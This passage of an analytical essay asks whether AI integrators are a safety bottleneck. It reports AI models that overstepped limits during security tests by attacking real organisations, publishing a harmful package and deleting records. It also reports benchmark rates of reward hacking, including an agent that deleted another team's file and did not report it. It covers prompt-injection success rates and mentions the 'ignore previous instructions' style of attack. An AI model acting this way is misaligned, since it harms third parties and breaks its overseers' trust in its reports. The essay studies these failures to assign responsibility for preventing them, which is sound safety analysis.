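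Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its models had entered the real systems of three organisations during security tests. Its September assessment added a fourth case. One outside partner had built all the tests, and the instructions described the environment to the models as a simulation without internet access. The environment was actually online, which Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes to a misunderstanding between the two companies. As is normal for such tests, the models also ran without the cybersecurity safeguards in Anthropic's released products.

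Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package that 15 outside systems installed. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and deleted some of its records. An internal research model broke into other organisations' accounts but stopped when it identified them as real.

Other experts had similar trouble. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a case at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. Its testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 access to the live internet, where the model took unauthorised actions.

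These incidents count against the idea that experts would integrate models safely, but they also suggest that integration matters. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos likewise concludes that the security fundamentals of the past three decades still decide the outcome.

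Anthropic also recreated part of the situation in a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. Switching to a better model would have helped a great deal, but cutting the connection would have helped more. The 30% rate may not apply to real systems, because the newer models took such actions only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation.

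OpenAI's escaped agents showed that isolation is not a complete solution either. In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures, but by September it had concluded that the models were also at fault, because they had misread evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

The incidents cannot show how much expertise helps, because it is unknown how often ordinary integrators make comparable mistakes. The experts failed rarely and disclosed their failures. According to Willison (2026), the July review covered 141,006 test runs and found six that had gone wrong, or about one in 23,500. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious. A small integrator might have kept no records to search. But even Anthropic started looking only after OpenAI's disclosure, and it found the January incident in August.

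### Twenty models on the same tasks

A developer might gain more from choosing a better model than from learning how models fail. The strongest evidence for this comes from Gray Swan, the security company whose attacks appear in the system cards described earlier. On 1 December 2026 it launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests.

One of these tests measures *reward hacking*, in which an agent takes a shortcut that looks like success without properly doing the job. In one example, an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it. A pharmacy's agent might similarly clear a waiting list by cancelling every entry on it.

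Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios, repeating each variant five times, and counted the share of runs in which the agent cheated.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four downloadable models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
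| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The worst model cheated nearly 80 times as often as the best. Even a developer who had already decided to buy from Google could have got a cheating rate of 8.0% or 62.8%, depending on the model. The ranking of the best few models is much less informative because the margins of error are wide. For Opus 5.5, for example, Faisal gives a range of 1.2% to 7.8%.

Gray Swan has a commercial interest in staying on good terms with the companies it ranks. It helps Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind test models before release, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Reflection AI sponsor prizes in its latest public contest (Kahn, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, 2026). Zico Kolter, a Gray Swan co-founder, chairs OpenAI's safety and security committee (Axios, *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board*, 2026), and OpenAI's models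 took the first four places.

Gray Swan says it pays for the public tests itself, keeps full editorial control and has a conflict-of-interest policy (IT Business Net's *Gray Swan Launches Frontier Hazard Tracker to Advance Independent AI Safety Measurement*, 2026). Some of its partners did poorly in the results. Google DeepMind's model came last for cheating, and Nvidia, which helped develop 12 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks, made the model that was easiest to attack by prompt injection. Outsiders can't check the questions because Gray Swan keeps them secret to stop anyone training a model on them. Favouritism could affect the order at the top but is unlikely to explain a gap as large as 0.8% to 62.8%.

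Other tests show that the task matters too. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at an early version of one coding test. In Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), the lowest rate among 13 models was 0%, also from a Claude model. These were different tests and not always the same version of Claude, so neither figure contradicts the 4.1%. But the variation means that a developer can't expect a published rate to hold in her own product.

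Definitions of cheating also differ. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) counts an action as cheating if it goes outside the permitted scope or breaks an explicit rule. It uses an AI monitor to find such actions and treats the results as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some.

The best reply to this objection is that the integrator chooses the model. The tracker shows how much can depend on that choice. Reading a ranking takes no expertise in machine learning, but knowing which ranking to read is harder. The ranking for prompt injection differs from the one for cheating, and two Gemini 4 models do best. Attackers who tried 15 attacks got through to them 2.3% and 2.5% of the time, compared with 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти*, 2026). For a public customer-service chat, the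 prompt-injection ranking is more relevant than the cheating one.

Limits on permissions still matter when the model is well chosen. Gray Swan designed its scenarios to tempt the agents, so cheating should be rarer in ordinary work. But suppose the pharmacy's agent can cancel bookings and faces such a temptation once a day. It would cheat about 229 times a year with the worst model and about three times with the best. If it can only propose cancellations for staff to approve, it can't cancel anything by itself with either model, although staff would have to reject far more bad proposals with the worst one.

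### Time, incentives and ordinary security

Integrators might be a bottleneck for AI safety for reasons other than a lack of machine-learning expertise. The students in the password experiment did much better when somebody asked them for a secure solution, and developers who knew that providers retire models still missed the deadlines. The open databases and exposed keys were failures of ordinary web security.

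In Gray Swan's public contests, people win money by getting models to break their rules. The most successful contestant on the original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne. Matt Fredrikson, the company's chief executive, told Kahn that an undergraduate without a technical background could probably become fairly competent "without years and years of experience". People can evidently learn at least this way of finding failures without training in machine learning.

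But agents have made the work harder. Fredrikson says setting up a realistic test and planning an attack on an agent takes much more technical skill than fooling a chatbot did, and that fewer people are able and willing to do it. Kolter says attackers once succeeded by telling a model to ignore its previous instructions, but now write long, elaborate passages that mix instructions with apparent context. The skills Fredrikson describes seem closer to software engineering and security than to training models, but many web developers lack them too.

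A shortage of time can also make a shortage of expertise worse. If the pharmacy's manager allows one day for testing, a specialist will know which 20 questions are likely to reveal a fault, while the web developer may spend most of the day working out what to test. The specialist also knows to retest a model's refusals after fine-tuning, which a developer is unlikely to think of just by being careful.

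No published study appears to compare finished AI products built by machine-learning experts with similar products built by others. Huang and colleagues' ratings of seven coding tools come closest, but the tools differed in far more than their makers' expertise. The review of mental-health chatbots found that those designed by clinicians did better, but that finding is about subject knowledge rather than machine-learning expertise.

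Researchers could test the bottleneck claim by asking many teams to build the same pharmacy assistant. Some teams would consist of machine-learning specialists and others of web developers, and half of each group would use a cheap model and half the best one available. Another group of web developers would get an extra week and a written list of safety requirements. If the specialists' assistants failed much less often whichever model they used, that would strongly support the bottleneck claim. If the extra week and the list reduced failures as much as expertise did, the remedy would be better management. The results would still depend on the task, because expertise can make little difference to a simple assistant, such as one that only gives opening hours.

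### Who can prevent each harm most cheaply

Narayanan and Kapoor mention the *least cost avoider principle*, a rule from the economics of law that assigns responsibility for a harm to whoever can prevent it at the lowest cost. Under this rule, different parties are responsible for different harms described in the earlier sections.

| Harm | Who can prevent it most cheaply | How |
|---|---|---|
| Help with chemical or biological weapons | Provider | Refusals, filters and monitoring of accounts |
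| Agents that cheat at their tasks | Provider | Training and testing before release |
| Refusals lost in a provider's fine-tuning service | Provider | An automatic test of each new version |
| Open databases in apps by people who can't program | Platform | Private tables by default |
| Toolkits that run any command they receive | Platform | Blocking commands that nobody has approved |
| One customer seeing another's bookings | Integrator | A permission check on the server |
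| Advice from outdated leaflets | Integrator | A pharmacist who reviews them |
| A toy that discusses sex with children | Integrator | A narrow range of topics and an hour of testing |
| Unsafe use of unreleased models inside a provider | Provider, with a regulator to check | Outside inspection |
| Products whose failures harm only strangers | Maker, with a regulator to compel it | Minimum requirements and fines |

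The placements are judgements, since nobody has measured most of these costs. "Platform" here includes app builders, database services and the makers of programming toolkits.

Whether a platform or its developers should handle a safety task often depends on how many people would have to act. Suppose that adding an access rule takes each of a thousand developers one day, and that making the rule a default takes a platform 100 days. The default saves 900 days of work and also protects the customers of developers who would never have added the rule. A platform would save little by checking pharmacies' leaflets, because somebody would still have to read every pharmacy's leaflets, and the pharmacies already employ people who can judge them.

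Regulators rarely prevent harm directly. They are useful when the party that could prevent it cheaply has too little reason to, as with the makers of insecure cameras, or when outsiders can't see whether that party has acted. The clearest example of such hidden conduct is a provider's internal use of its own models. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR, a nonprofit that tests models, was getting access similar to an employee's and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic gave that access voluntarily, but a regulator could require it of every provider whose models are capable enough.

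Some harms have no single party best placed to prevent them. With prompt injection, the provider can make attacks succeed less often for everyone, while the integrator can limit what a successful attack exposes. With wrong medical advice, the provider can correct a model's error about a drug in every product at once, while a pharmacy using the model can send questions about doses to a pharmacist. Neither can rely on the other, because the provider doesn't know which products lack a pharmacist and the pharmacy doesn't know where the model is wrong.

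More of the risk depends on the integrator when it runs a downloaded model on its own server, because it then has to do the provider's part of the work too. Downloadable models also did much worse than the best hosted ones in Gray Swan's tests of cheating and prompt injection, which gives a small company without specialists another reason to use a hosted model.
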